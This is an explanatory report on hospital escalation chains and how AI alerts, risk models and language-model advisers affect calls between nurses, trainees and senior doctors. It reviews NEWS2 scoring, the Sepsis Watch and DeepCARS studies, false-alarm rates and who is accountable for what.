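# Accountability and escalation in hospitals when AI advises junior clinicians

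## How hospital escalation works and where AI enters it

Hospitals leave much of the hour-to-hour care of patients to junior staff and rely on them to call for help when a patient is getting worse. Clinicians call this process escalation. Someone at the bedside notices the problem, tells someone with more authority or skill, and gets a response. If any step fails, a patient can deteriorate for hours even though staff who could help are nearby. Software has supported escalation for years, mostly by combining vital signs into a warning score. Some newer tools use machine learning to predict which patients will become critically ill, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can answer the kind of question a junior doctor would otherwise ask a senior one.

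### The chain of command

On an ordinary ward, the nurse measures the patient's vital signs and, if worried, tells the nurse in charge and then the first-line doctor, usually a trainee in the first years after medical school. That doctor examines the patient and either deals with the problem or phones a more experienced trainee, who may be covering several wards. Above them is the senior, the doctor with final responsibility for the patient, who at night is often on call by phone from home. British and American titles for these roles correspond only roughly.

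| Place in the chain | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside | Ward nurse, then nurse in charge | Bedside nurse, then charge nurse |
| First-line trainee | Foundation doctor (first two years) | Intern (first year) or junior resident |
| Experienced trainee | Registrar | Senior resident or fellow |
| Senior | Consultant | Attending physician |
| Route across the chain | Critical care outreach team or medical emergency team | Rapid response team |

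"Resident" is the word most likely to mislead, because it means different things in the UK and the US. In the UK it replaced "junior doctor" in September 2024 and covers more than 50,000 doctors, some just out of medical school and some with a decade of experience, according to BBC News' *NHS junior doctors to be known as resident doctors after job title*. The BMA, the doctors' union, kept older words such as "registrar" to distinguish grades (*Junior doctors are changing their title to ‘resident doctors’*, 2024). Barnes-Jewish Hospital's *What is Academic Medicine* defines an American resident as a doctor in the three to seven years of specialty training, and a fellow as one who has finished that and is training in a narrower field.

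Senior trainees also supervise junior ones. New York Medical College's *GME Policy on Supervision of Residents* provides for this, and requires each training programme to list the events, such as the admission of an unstable patient, after which a resident must contact the supervising faculty member. For those events, at least, escalation does not depend on whether the trainee thinks it is necessary.

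Ward staff can bypass the escalation chain by calling a rapid response team. A nurse whose patient meets set criteria can do so without first persuading the ward's own doctors. The make-up of these teams varies a good deal. O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate as per the early warning*, describe one American team of a hospital physician, a critical care nurse and a respiratory therapist, and another, in a 156-bed community hospital, that nurses led and no doctor had to join.

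England has since added another escalation route. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff had not acted on her family's concerns, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had been moved to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, any member of staff, patient or relative who thinks that nobody is responding to a patient's deterioration can ask a different team for a review, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). Staff made 1,781 such calls between September 2024 and February 2026, and 1,080 of them (61 percent) helped to identify acute deterioration, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). Across all callers, 4,047 of 12,301 calls helped to identify it. Excluding staff calls, the rate for patients and families was about 28 percent.

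So staff who go outside their own chain of command are right more often than not. Martha's parents read the staff figure as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge still affect care every day. That seems plausible, though we can't tell from a count of calls how often the usual team had already refused to come. The scheme is due to reach every accident and emergency department by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

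### How a score becomes a required call

Most UK hospitals do not leave the decision to call entirely to judgement. They use the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which the Royal College of Physicians (2017) revised as NEWS2. It is a deterioration score of the simplest kind, and a nurse can work it out on paper. The nurse takes six measurements, each of which earns 0 to 3 points according to how far it lies from the normal range, and adds 2 points if the patient is on supplemental oxygen. Take an invented patient with a chest infection, scored with the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

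| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95 percent | 1 |
| Supplemental oxygen | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 per minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 8 |

None of these readings would cause much alarm alone, and none scores the maximum of 3, but together they total 8. For a total of 7 or more, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to immediately inform a registrar or more senior doctor on the patient's medical team. It also requires continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

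If the same patient had the same saturation while breathing room air, the total would be 6. That is above the threshold of 5, so the nurse would still have to tell the medical team at once and request an urgent assessment, but would not be required to involve the registrar. At totals of 1 to 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call anyone. If any single measurement scores 3, the nurse must inform the ward's doctors even when the total is low. The scores therefore determine how senior the first person called must be, as well as how soon to call.

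Patients who reach higher thresholds are at greater risk. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 30-day mortality was 5.5 percent for those whose first score was 0 to 4, 11.3 percent at 5 or 6, and 27.6 percent at 9 or more. The thresholds also create a lot of work. The Royal College of Physicians estimates that in a typical large UK hospital about a fifth of all sets of observations may reach a score of 5, and about a tenth may reach 7.

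The score also has known gaps. It counts supplemental oxygen only as yes or no, so it may not rise when a patient needs more and more oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* raises this problem for COVID-19. The college asks staff to escalate whenever a COVID-19 patient needs more oxygen, whatever the total score.

The college says that staff who think the score understates the danger must escalate to a more senior decision-maker, and that clinical concern always overrides a low score. Staff who think the score overstates the danger should also consult someone more senior, who decides whether to stand down. The college recommends that staff record their reasons for not acting on a score.

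Hospitals turn these national rules into local ones. Shah and Heathcote's *The Use of a Critical Illness Risk Assessment Tool* describes one English hospital's version. The nurse in charge assesses the patient, and the ward co-ordinator becomes involved. At a score of 7 or more, a "senior doctor" reviews the patient and the hospital's response team receives a referral. "Senior doctor" here means a specialty trainee or above, so a patient can go through every step without a consultant knowing.

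### Why staff do not call

Nobody has a good single figure for how often staff fail to escalate. Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, cite a range of 10 to 50 percent from earlier work. The range is probably so wide as much because studies define failure differently as because hospitals differ. The results look even worse on a very strict test. In one study of serious adverse events, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, staff had followed the escalation protocol exactly in 8 percent of cases.

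Some of this non-compliance is sensible. Ede's team watched 151 escalations in two English hospital trusts and could classify 137 of them by type. In 36 percent of those, the caller was passing on a raised score mainly because policy required it, with little concern about the patient. Clinicians who skip calls like these may be saving a colleague's time, and perhaps sparing the patient needless tests. A raw failure rate counts them the same as a nurse who was frightened and said nothing.

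The evidence on why staff stay silent when it is dangerous to do so comes mostly from interviews. O'Neill's team combined 18 qualitative studies from seven countries, with 599 participants, who often described the reception they expected if they called. Staff feared being reprimanded or looking stupid, and in eight of the studies, members of the rapid response team had been rude or dismissive to callers. One American nurse said that after a hostile response, nurses "don't want to call again". *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* (Flenady, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) reports much the same from 20 nurses and 10 doctors in Queensland, Australia. One nurse said that doctors commonly reacted to a night call from a regional hospital with "why are you doing that, stop calling me".

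Staff also clash over who is responsible for the patient. Eight of O'Neill's studies described hierarchy as a barrier, and in some of them ward doctors took a call to the rapid response team as an insult because the nurse had bypassed them. First-year doctors in Ireland had the opposite complaint, that some nurses used the score to hand over a problem and "wash their hands" of it. In Queensland, one nurse saw emergency team calls as "behaviour modification" for doctors who did not come when asked, because they then had to explain their absence to the team.

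Staff also fail to call for help for reasons other than fear and rank. Shearer and colleagues, whose work Flenady and colleagues summarise, interviewed 83 clinicians involved in failures to activate a response. The most common reason was that bedside staff thought they had the situation under control, and so saw no need to call.

Workload affects an earlier step in the process, when staff need to notice that a patient is deteriorating. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* (Ede, Petrinic and colleagues, 2021) synthesised 24 qualitative studies. In 13 of them, heavy workload and thin staffing made it harder for staff to detect deterioration and escalate it. The synthesis also has the best evidence on concerns that aren't backed by a score. In 16 studies, staff picked up "soft signals": pale skin, an odd pattern of breathing, a change of personality, or a patient's own complaint. NEWS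 and similar scores capture few of these signals. A score does make it easier to call for help, because it gives people who don't know each other a common language and helps the caller avoid seeming vague. Some nurses felt they had to wait until the patient got worse and the score justified their concern, while others called anyway.

In the 2024 observations by Ede and colleagues, 77 of the 151 escalations (51 percent) started for reasons other than concern about the score, often bleeding, infection or chest pain. The figure is uncertain because a single researcher shadowed staff who were likely to be near escalations, only two of the 38 sessions were night shifts, and the observer could not count cases in which nobody called for help. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these data that a system that monitors only numbers would catch most of what nurses catch.

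The two syntheses agree closely, but seven papers appear in both, so they are not independent confirmations. Ten of O'Neill's 18 studies interviewed only nurses. The evidence is much better on the call from nurse to doctor than on the next calls up, from first-line trainee to registrar and from registrar to senior. The available evidence on those later calls is not encouraging. One interviewee in a London surgical study reported trouble reaching a senior because there was "no fixed framework for doing so", and doctors in Queensland said that consultants were not readily available to advise juniors on adjusting a patient's score thresholds.

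### Four places for an AI tool

An AI tool can enter the escalation chain at four points. It can prompt a call, answer the junior's question, prepare what the senior reads, or act itself. A single product may do more than one of these, but each disrupts a different conversation between people.

A tool that prompts a call does so with an AI alert, an unrequested warning from a predictive model that a patient may be at risk. In Sepsis Watch, an American system, these alerts lead a nurse to phone an emergency doctor. The interviews show why this is attractive, since an alert gives a hesitant caller the number they lack. Ede's team recorded a case in which automation of this general kind worked well. A specialist sepsis nurse, checking automated alerts at the start of a shift, referred a patient to the outreach team a few minutes before the ward nurse rang about the same patient. But when a model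 has put a patient at low risk, a nurse who can report only that the patient looks wrong may find the call harder to make, and the person receiving it may find it easier to dismiss.

A large language model acts as an AI adviser when a trainee asks it for a diagnosis, a dose or a plan. The trainee does not have to wake anyone or worry that someone will think the question stupid, which removes two of the best-documented reasons for not asking. But a call to a registrar also makes the registrar aware of the patient and lets them hear how the caller sounds, whereas an AI adviser that works from typed text has only what the trainee thought to type. In the 2024 study, an outreach team went to see a patient because the nurse's voice seemed unnerved, although the team did not expect to add much to the care.

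Other tools summarise the record or draft the handover note that a senior at home relies on. The senior and trainee still speak by phone, but the senior's view of the patient depends partly on what the software selected. Soft signals are especially likely to be missing, since nobody may have written them down. The senior may also be unable to tell which sentences the trainee checked against the patient.

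Software can also page the rapid response team or order a blood test without a person making the decision. In a simple version already used in some hospitals, electronic charts calculate NEWS and send automatic alerts. Automatic paging prevents staff from holding back a page because they fear a rebuke, but it also prevents them from holding one back because they judge it unnecessary. A fifth of observation sets reach the urgent threshold, so a team that had to answer every automatic page might soon learn to ignore them.

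In all four places the typical human error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A clinician may do something wrong because the machine advised it, or fail to do something necessary because the machine gave no warning. The second error is harder to notice in escalation, because a call that nobody makes leaves little record. Signs of the habit appear even with paper scores. Experienced staff in Queensland described junior nurses who saw a 5 and did what the chart required for a 5, without looking further. An override is the opposite act, a clinician's decision not to follow an AI output or the protocol it triggers. Overriding and accepting can each be wise or unwise, and neither shows bias unless the clinician failed to check.

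### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often say that someone is "responsible" for a patient without saying in which sense, and this vagueness causes more problems when AI is involved. Responsibility for a task means having the job of doing it, as when the nurse takes the observations and the first-line trainee reviews the patient. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to an employer, regulator, patient or court. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm.

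Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. If a trainee misjudges a patient and harm follows, the trainee was responsible for the task and may have to account for the decision to a regulator. The senior may have to account for the supervision. The hospital may have to pay compensation, because under vicarious liability an employer answers for its staff's negligence even when it was not at fault. Whether the trainee was negligent depends on the standard of care, and courts have disagreed about how much to allow for inexperience.

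In practice, whoever leaves a record also tends to be held accountable, and that is often the most junior person. A nurse in Queensland pointed out that audits check whether nurses have completed the chart, but never whether the doctor set its thresholds correctly. In a Singapore hospital, assistant nurses wanted a form showing that they had told the registered nurse about a deteriorating patient, so that nobody could later blame them for staying silent. O'Neill's team found similar accounts in the UK of junior staff being blamed after they had warned a senior colleague who did nothing.

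A hospital can give software a task but cannot make it accountable or liable, because a program has no licence to lose, cannot meaningfully answer a coroner's questions and cannot pay damages. Any accountability or liability for the output must therefore rest with people and organisations, including the clinician who used the software, the senior who supervised, the hospital that installed it and the company that built it.

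### A case at 3 a.m.

The following invented case strains the whole escalation chain at once. A 58-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 3 a.m. his nurse calls the first-year doctor (a foundation doctor in the UK or an intern in the US). She says he is grey and clammy, has become quieter since midnight, and does not look right to her.

His vital signs are close to normal. He is alert and breathing room air, with a respiration rate of 20, a saturation of 96 percent and a temperature of 37.6 °C. His blood pressure of 108 and pulse of 98 score one point each, so his NEWS is 2. The hospital's predictive model, which runs on its electronic records, also rates him at low risk. The doctor examines him, is unsure, and describes the case to an AI adviser, which suggests continued observation and a repeat set of vital signs in two hours. The registrar (in the US, a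 senior resident or fellow) is with an unstable patient in the emergency department and can take a phone call but cannot easily leave. The consultant or attending is asleep at home but can also be reached by phone. The hospital has a rapid response team.

A NEWS of 2 does not oblige anyone to call a doctor. The nurse was worried, so she took her concern to someone more senior, as the Royal College of Physicians asks. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can still call the rapid response team. The doctor now has to decide what to do, with a low NEWS, a low-risk rating from the model, a suggestion to wait, and a nurse who thinks all three are wrong.

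## Field studies of AI alerts that prompt one clinician to call another

In the 3 a.m. case, a nurse is worried about a patient whom the model rates as low risk. Field researchers have mostly studied the opposite situation, in which a model flags a patient who may not worry anyone at the bedside, and someone then has to phone a colleague. The best-documented example is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using in its emergency department in November 2018. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can develop within hours and is often fatal without treatment. No single test confirms it, and specialists reviewing the same cases often disagree about which patients have it.

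### From the tablet to the telephone

Duke had already tried sending warnings straight to the treating staff, through an earlier system based on NEWS that put pop-ups into the electronic record. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020), by Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, reports that the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and that staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who followed the Sepsis Watch project before its launch, writes in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) that nurses dismissed 63.4 percent. Because staff dismissed most of the warnings and patients did no better, the Sepsis Watch team decided that a nurse would look at the new model's output first and then telephone the doctor.

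The model is a recurrent neural network, a form of deep learning that suits data arriving over time. The team developed it on Duke's own records, about 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points. Its inputs include the patient's history, vital signs, test results and medicines. Every hour it produces a new estimate, for each adult patient in the department, of the risk of meeting Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes whether the patient meets those criteria already. People do the rest:

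1. A tablet shows every patient in the emergency department as a coloured card. Black means that the patient already meets the sepsis criteria, and red means that the model's risk score is above 60 percent.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, who is usually in another part of the building, checks the tablet between other duties.
3. For each black or red card, the nurse phones the attending physician (the senior) in the emergency department.
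4. The attending decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse may not diagnose or treat.
5. If the attending says yes, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and follows the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments due within three and six hours. The nurse phones again if something is late.

In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020), Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report the expected workload. In a department with roughly 200 visits a day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria on an average day and about 7 more were at high risk. At the red-card threshold, a score of 60 percent, the model's positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition) was 20 percent. The nurse could therefore expect five or six of the seven high-risk patients not to develop sepsis,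 and nobody should read the score as a literal probability.

The tracking in the last step may matter as much as the prediction. Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, and the hospital's pre-launch figures support this. About 90 percent of patients with sepsis had blood cultures taken within three hours, but only 51 percent had the cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics in that time. A nurse following up by telephone with a checklist could probably raise the second figure without machine learning.

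The Sepsis Watch nurse phones the attending directly, whereas a nurse's concern on an ordinary ward usually reaches the attending through the residents. The resident hears about the call afterwards, if the attending passes it on. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that attendings disliked this arrangement because it left them to inform the residents and bedside nurses. One said that having to track both down would be "burdensome". Several also thought that the tool would be more useful to residents, who were still developing their clinical skills, than to the experienced emergency physicians who received the alerts at Duke.

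### Phoning a senior doctor you have never met

Two overlapping studies describe how this worked in practice. For *The Human Body is a Black Box*, an independently funded anthropologist carried out 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed seven emergency attendings and eight rapid response nurses between January and April 2019, a few months after launch. Both papers come largely from the team that built the tool, and four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped design it. Sandhu's team interviewed no residents, so the account of the trainees' role comes from their seniors.

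Rapid response nurses had little contact with emergency physicians before the project. One nurse said of the physicians, "They don't know who we are". During the project, the nurses phoned senior doctors about patients the model had rated as high risk. The nurses had never seen these patients, but the doctors had often already examined them. Doctors sometimes asked why a patient's score was high, which neither they nor the nurses could explain. In the early weeks, some doctors also feared that if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis, the call would count against them in a malpractice claim.

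Nurses dealt with this mostly through tact. They grouped several patients from one area of the department into a single call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. They also read the patient's chart before calling so they could show the doctor that they knew the case, for instance by mentioning that the doctor had already ordered a lactate test. The designers had not planned for this chart review, but nurses added it because calls went badly without it.

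Elish and her co-author Elizabeth Watkins call this repair work. According to a summary by Data & Society, the research institute where Elish worked, they argue that a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, which people have to repair before the technology can work. At Duke, nurses did most of this work by managing the difference in rank and choosing how to present a risk score to a doctor. Elish and Watkins add that this labour is mostly hidden and that institutions undervalue it compared with building models. The hospital did budget for some of it. In the month before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two departments. But a project budget wouldn't record the skill that went into individual phone calls, which was much of the skill involved.

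The tact caused delays. Nurses who were unsure about a high-risk patient often waited for more results to appear in the record before they rang, and a doctor busy with a resuscitation might be unreachable for an hour or two. The model's main advantage over an attentive clinician is that it can flag a patient hours earlier, so each of these delays reduces its value. Sandhu and colleagues list them as a safety problem to fix in later versions.

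The nurses also avoided disagreeing with doctors. "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician," one said, adding that the doctor knew the patient while the nurse was looking at a screen. This division of labour is reasonable when the doctor has examined the patient carefully. But it also means that the call informed the senior clinician without giving the nurse any more standing to press a concern, which nurses also lacked in the interviews on ordinary escalation.

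Doctors were less impressed with the tool than nurses were. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures for a patient reliably led to a call an hour later. The model's inputs include what clinicians have already done, such as ordering a test or giving an antibiotic, so some calls must have told doctors what they already suspected. Such calls can still be useful. The same physician admitted thinking of infection in these patients without being worried enough to start full treatment, and a second prompt might change that. Doctors also told Sandhu's team that even when they did not believe an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

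After these interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the emergency doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. It had already changed the follow-up calls so that the rapid response nurse spoke directly to the patient's bedside nurse instead of going through a charge nurse.

It is less clear whether patients benefited. Sendak and colleagues planned to compare patients before and after the launch, with completion of the sepsis bundle as the main outcome, and Duke University's trial registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the evaluation as completed. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the tool, states that the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle since launch. That figure must use a different measure from the 51 percent baseline, which cannot double without exceeding 100 percent. Even a real doubling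 would not show that the model caused it, because the hospital introduced the model together with the nurse, the phone call, the checklist and weekly performance reports. Everyone in the department also knew that sepsis was under scrutiny, and one attending described imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses upstairs looking down, and "just waiting for their call".

### How many of the calls are false alarms

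*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for predicting general deterioration on hospital wards, not just sepsis. It used the same 362,926 hospital stays for each score, from seven hospital sites in the Yale New Haven system. Three were simple scores of the NEWS type. The other three were commercial AI products, including eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index, which is from the maker of a widely used electronic record. The researchers counted patients as having deteriorated if they died on the ward or went directly from it to intensive care. That happened in 16,693 stays, or 46 in every 1,000.

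From their counts it is possible to work out what a caller would face. Take NEWS at its usual urgent threshold of 5. Over a whole stay its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who reach the threshold beforehand, was 84.2 percent. Its specificity, the share of the other patients who never reach it, works out at 70.8 percent. In 1,000 patients, then, 46 deteriorate and the score flags 84.2 percent of them, which is about 39. The remaining 954 do not deteriorate, but the score flags 29.2 percent of them anyway, which is about 279. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

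| Score and threshold | Patients flagged per 1,000 | True | False | Deteriorated without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 or more | 318 | 39 | 279 | 7 |
| eCART, 94 or more | 203 | 39 | 165 | 7 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 or more | 335 | 38 | 297 | 8 |
| NEWS, 7 or more | 142 | 31 | 111 | 15 |
| eCART, 97 or more | 129 | 35 | 94 | 11 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 or more | 105 | 25 | 80 | 21 |

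(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

At the lower threshold, eCART found almost exactly as many deteriorating patients as NEWS, with about 114 fewer false alarms per 1,000. That is a gain for whoever has to make the calls, but using AI doesn't guarantee it. At the same threshold, the Epic index produced more false alarms than NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, and caught slightly fewer deteriorating patients. Edelson has a post at AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison. The company has no stake in NEWS, so the post is less of a reason to doubt the result for NEWS.

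The ratio of false alarms to true ones matters more than the total for the person who must phone a senior. With a NEWS threshold of 5, there are about seven false alarms for each true one. If the cases were independent, a nurse who called about five flagged patients would have roughly an even chance that none would deteriorate. At Sepsis Watch's rate of 20 percent true alarms, the chance is about one in three. A nurse could therefore get a reputation for raising false alarms despite acting correctly each time. Staff on ordinary wards already hold back from calling because they fear a hostile reception, so a run of false alarms seems likely to make the next call harder, though Edelson's team did not study callers.

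Raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 spares the caller 168 false alarms per 1,000 patients, but twice as many patients then deteriorate without a flag. The median time from the first score at the threshold to deterioration also falls, from 31 hours to 8. For the Epic index at its higher threshold, the median was one hour, which leaves little time for a trainee to examine the patient and reach a senior.

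These figures probably overstate false alerts somewhat, because an alert counts as false if a nurse responds to it, the doctor treats the patient and the patient recovers on the ward. Some of this must have happened, since rapid response nurses were receiving mobile alerts at four of the seven sites. But the figures can also understate the number of calls, because they count each patient once, while a score can cross the threshold repeatedly during one stay and each crossing may mean another call. The last column of the table shows that between 7 and 21 patients in every 1,000 deteriorated without ever reaching the threshold. The patient in the 3 a.m. case would belong to this group if he does turn out to be seriously ill.

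### Alerts to seniors when the trainees have gone

In November 2023, Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea introduced DeepCARS, a deep-learning system that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards. The system gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches 91, it texts the attending physician and messages the ward's nurse station at the same time, so the alert reaches the attending without a nurse having to decide whether to call or a trainee having to pass it on. The attending should then assess the patient.

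South Korea's resident doctors resigned en masse in early 2024, and medical students went on prolonged leave. The hospital cut its working beds from 1,178 to 880, according to *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025). The study examined how doctors responded to 830 ward patients whose DeepCARS score reached 91 between March 2024 and February 2025, during the shortage. It excluded patients who had already decided against life-sustaining treatment.

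Doctors took some action for 489 of the 830 patients (59 percent) and only observed the other 341. In hospital, 38.2 percent of the patients they acted on died, compared with 1.8 percent of those they only observed. (The abstract gives 34.8 and 9.7 percent, which do not fit the paper's own total of 193 deaths.) Jang and colleagues take the gap as evidence of good clinical judgement. The model uses vital signs but not frailty, dementia or whether the patient can walk, and they think the doctors correctly identified which patients were in real danger among those the model had rated alike.

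The low number of deaths among untreated alerts, six out of 341, gives this view some support. But "action" covered very different things. For 181 patients it meant a consultation with a specialist, and 3.3 percent of them died. Another 114 went to intensive care, and 47.4 percent died. For the largest group, 194 patients, it meant a formal decision not to use intensive care or resuscitation, and 65.5 percent died. About two-thirds of the deaths in the "action" group therefore followed a decision to withhold life support. In many cases the doctors were both identifying who would die and deciding, with the patient or family, how far to try to prevent it.

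Of the 830 patients, 567 (68 percent) first reached the alert threshold out of hours, when trainees do much of the work in teaching hospitals. Doctors acted on 58 percent of those alerts and 62 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So with most of the trainees gone, the remaining seniors did not visibly neglect the out-of-hours alerts. They may still have been slower to reach those patients, but Jang and colleagues had no reliable data on the time between an alert and what followed. They also had no comparison with the period before the resignations. The study shows that a hospital short of residents could send alerts to seniors and get decisions back, but it can't show that the alerts made up for the missing residents.

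### What happened to patients

A larger study of the same product appears to have reached the opposite result. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions in 2023 triggered a DeepCARS alert at Inha University Hospital, also in South Korea. All staff could see the alerts in the electronic record. A rapid response team of five intensive care doctors and five nurses reviewed them on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and advised the ward. The ward's doctors were free to ignore the advice.

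Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours and took no extra action for the other 1,497. About 15 patients in the first group (1.06 percent) then had a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 in the second (2.07 percent). About 24 patients in the first group (1.70 percent) died in hospital, compared with about 41 in the second (2.74 percent). After adjusting for age, sex, department and several other factors, Park's team estimated a 46 percent reduction in arrests and a 35 percent reduction in deaths.

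Patients whose doctors acted on an alert were far more likely to die in the Pusan study and less likely to die in the Inha study. Neither result shows whether responding harms or helps patients. In both studies the clinicians' own behaviour determined which group a patient belonged to, so each comparison mixes the effect of responding with the reasons for responding. Doctors may act because a patient looks very ill, which makes responding appear harmful, or because the patient is on a well-staffed ward during the day, which makes it appear helpful.

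The Inha result has two weaknesses of this kind. The rapid response team worked only in the daytime on weekdays, so alerts at night and at weekends were less likely to get a response, and patients at those times may do worse for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for the weekday of admission but not for the hour of the alert. A patient who arrested before anyone could react to an alert would also have counted as one for whom staff took no action. Park's team found that adverse outcomes were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within 4 hours. Faster responses may explain this, but so may differences between the patients. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

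Comparing whole hospitals before and after they install an alert avoids part of this problem, because doctors' choices don't determine which group a patient is in. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, using 164,761 admissions to three smaller Korean hospitals that had no rapid response team. The system, DeepCARS, showed on-screen alerts to bedside nurses and the responsible physicians. Nobody had to respond, and the hospitals hired no extra staff. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21 percent lower with the system, and deaths in hospital were 15 percent lower.

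Arrests are rare, so the absolute change was small. There were 102 among about 71,000 admissions before the system was introduced and 108 among about 94,000 afterward, or roughly three fewer per 10,000 admissions. A larger problem is that there is little evidence of how the alerts could have reduced arrests. If they got help to patients sooner, the time from alert to critical care or to stronger antibiotics should have fallen. Both times were shorter on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals can also improve over time for unrelated reasons, and the later period overlapped with the residents' resignations, which may have changed who was admitted where. When the researchers matched patients within the same hospital and calendar year, the difference in deaths remained, but the difference in arrests was no longer statistically significant. VUNO employees co-wrote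 this paper too.

Work on sepsis alerts comes closer to testing the link between the person who receives an alert and the person who must act on it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a before-and-after study in two emergency departments, where completion of the sepsis bundle rose by 5.0 percentage points and deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. In about 55 percent of cases, nurses recorded that they had told the treating clinician of a concern about sepsis, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This would be consistent with the nurse's call speeding up treatment, but nurses may also have been quicker to speak up about patients who were plainly ill and would have received prompt antibiotics anyway.

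*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a collaboration with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, treats the nurse's response to a sepsis alert as a factor in whether the physician completes the required care. On that view, a hospital that audits only its physicians' compliance may miss the earlier influence of a nurse who dismissed the alert or passed it on without conviction.

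Randomised trials address the problem of who gets a response, because chance decides which patients have the alert. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two such trials in sepsis. In one, which had 598 patients at a single hospital, a warning flag in the electronic record also sent an automatic notice to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 with standard care. In the other, which had 574 patients at a Thai hospital, a real-time alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, although the median time improved by only four minutes.

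The pharmacist trial is more interesting for escalation because the pharmacist is outside the chain from nurse to trainee to senior and has a direct interest in one task, getting the drug to the patient. An alert to a pharmacist doesn't require anyone to challenge a doctor's diagnosis. But every patient in the alert group had both the flag and the notice, so the trial can't separate the pharmacist's contribution from the flag's effect.

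The wider literature on sepsis alerts also tends to support their use. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients and found lower mortality and faster treatment where departments used alerts. The review covers simple electronic rules and manual notifications as well as AI, so it is better evidence for having some organised warning than for any particular model.

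The most useful evidence for general wards is still to come. In October 2026 Kim, Kim and colleagues published the protocol for VITAL-MD, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. In this stepped-wedge trial, all participating groups eventually get the alert, but they start in random order. This should separate the effect of the alert from general improvement over time, which the before-and-after studies could not do. VUNO's staff are again among the researchers.

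### When the nurse thinks the alert is wrong

None of these studies gives much attention to the nurse who receives an alert, examines the patient and concludes that the software is wrong. At Duke this situation hardly arose, because the nurse was far from the patient and the attending made the decision. Elsewhere a sepsis flag can start a protocol that the bedside nurse must carry out, so a nurse who disagrees has to escalate to avoid following it. Two American nurses have described this to reporters, each giving a personal account of one patient.

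Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a newly arrived patient whom the hospital's computer system had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid straight away. Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis and objected, because the patient's kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The plan changed only when a nearby physician stepped in.

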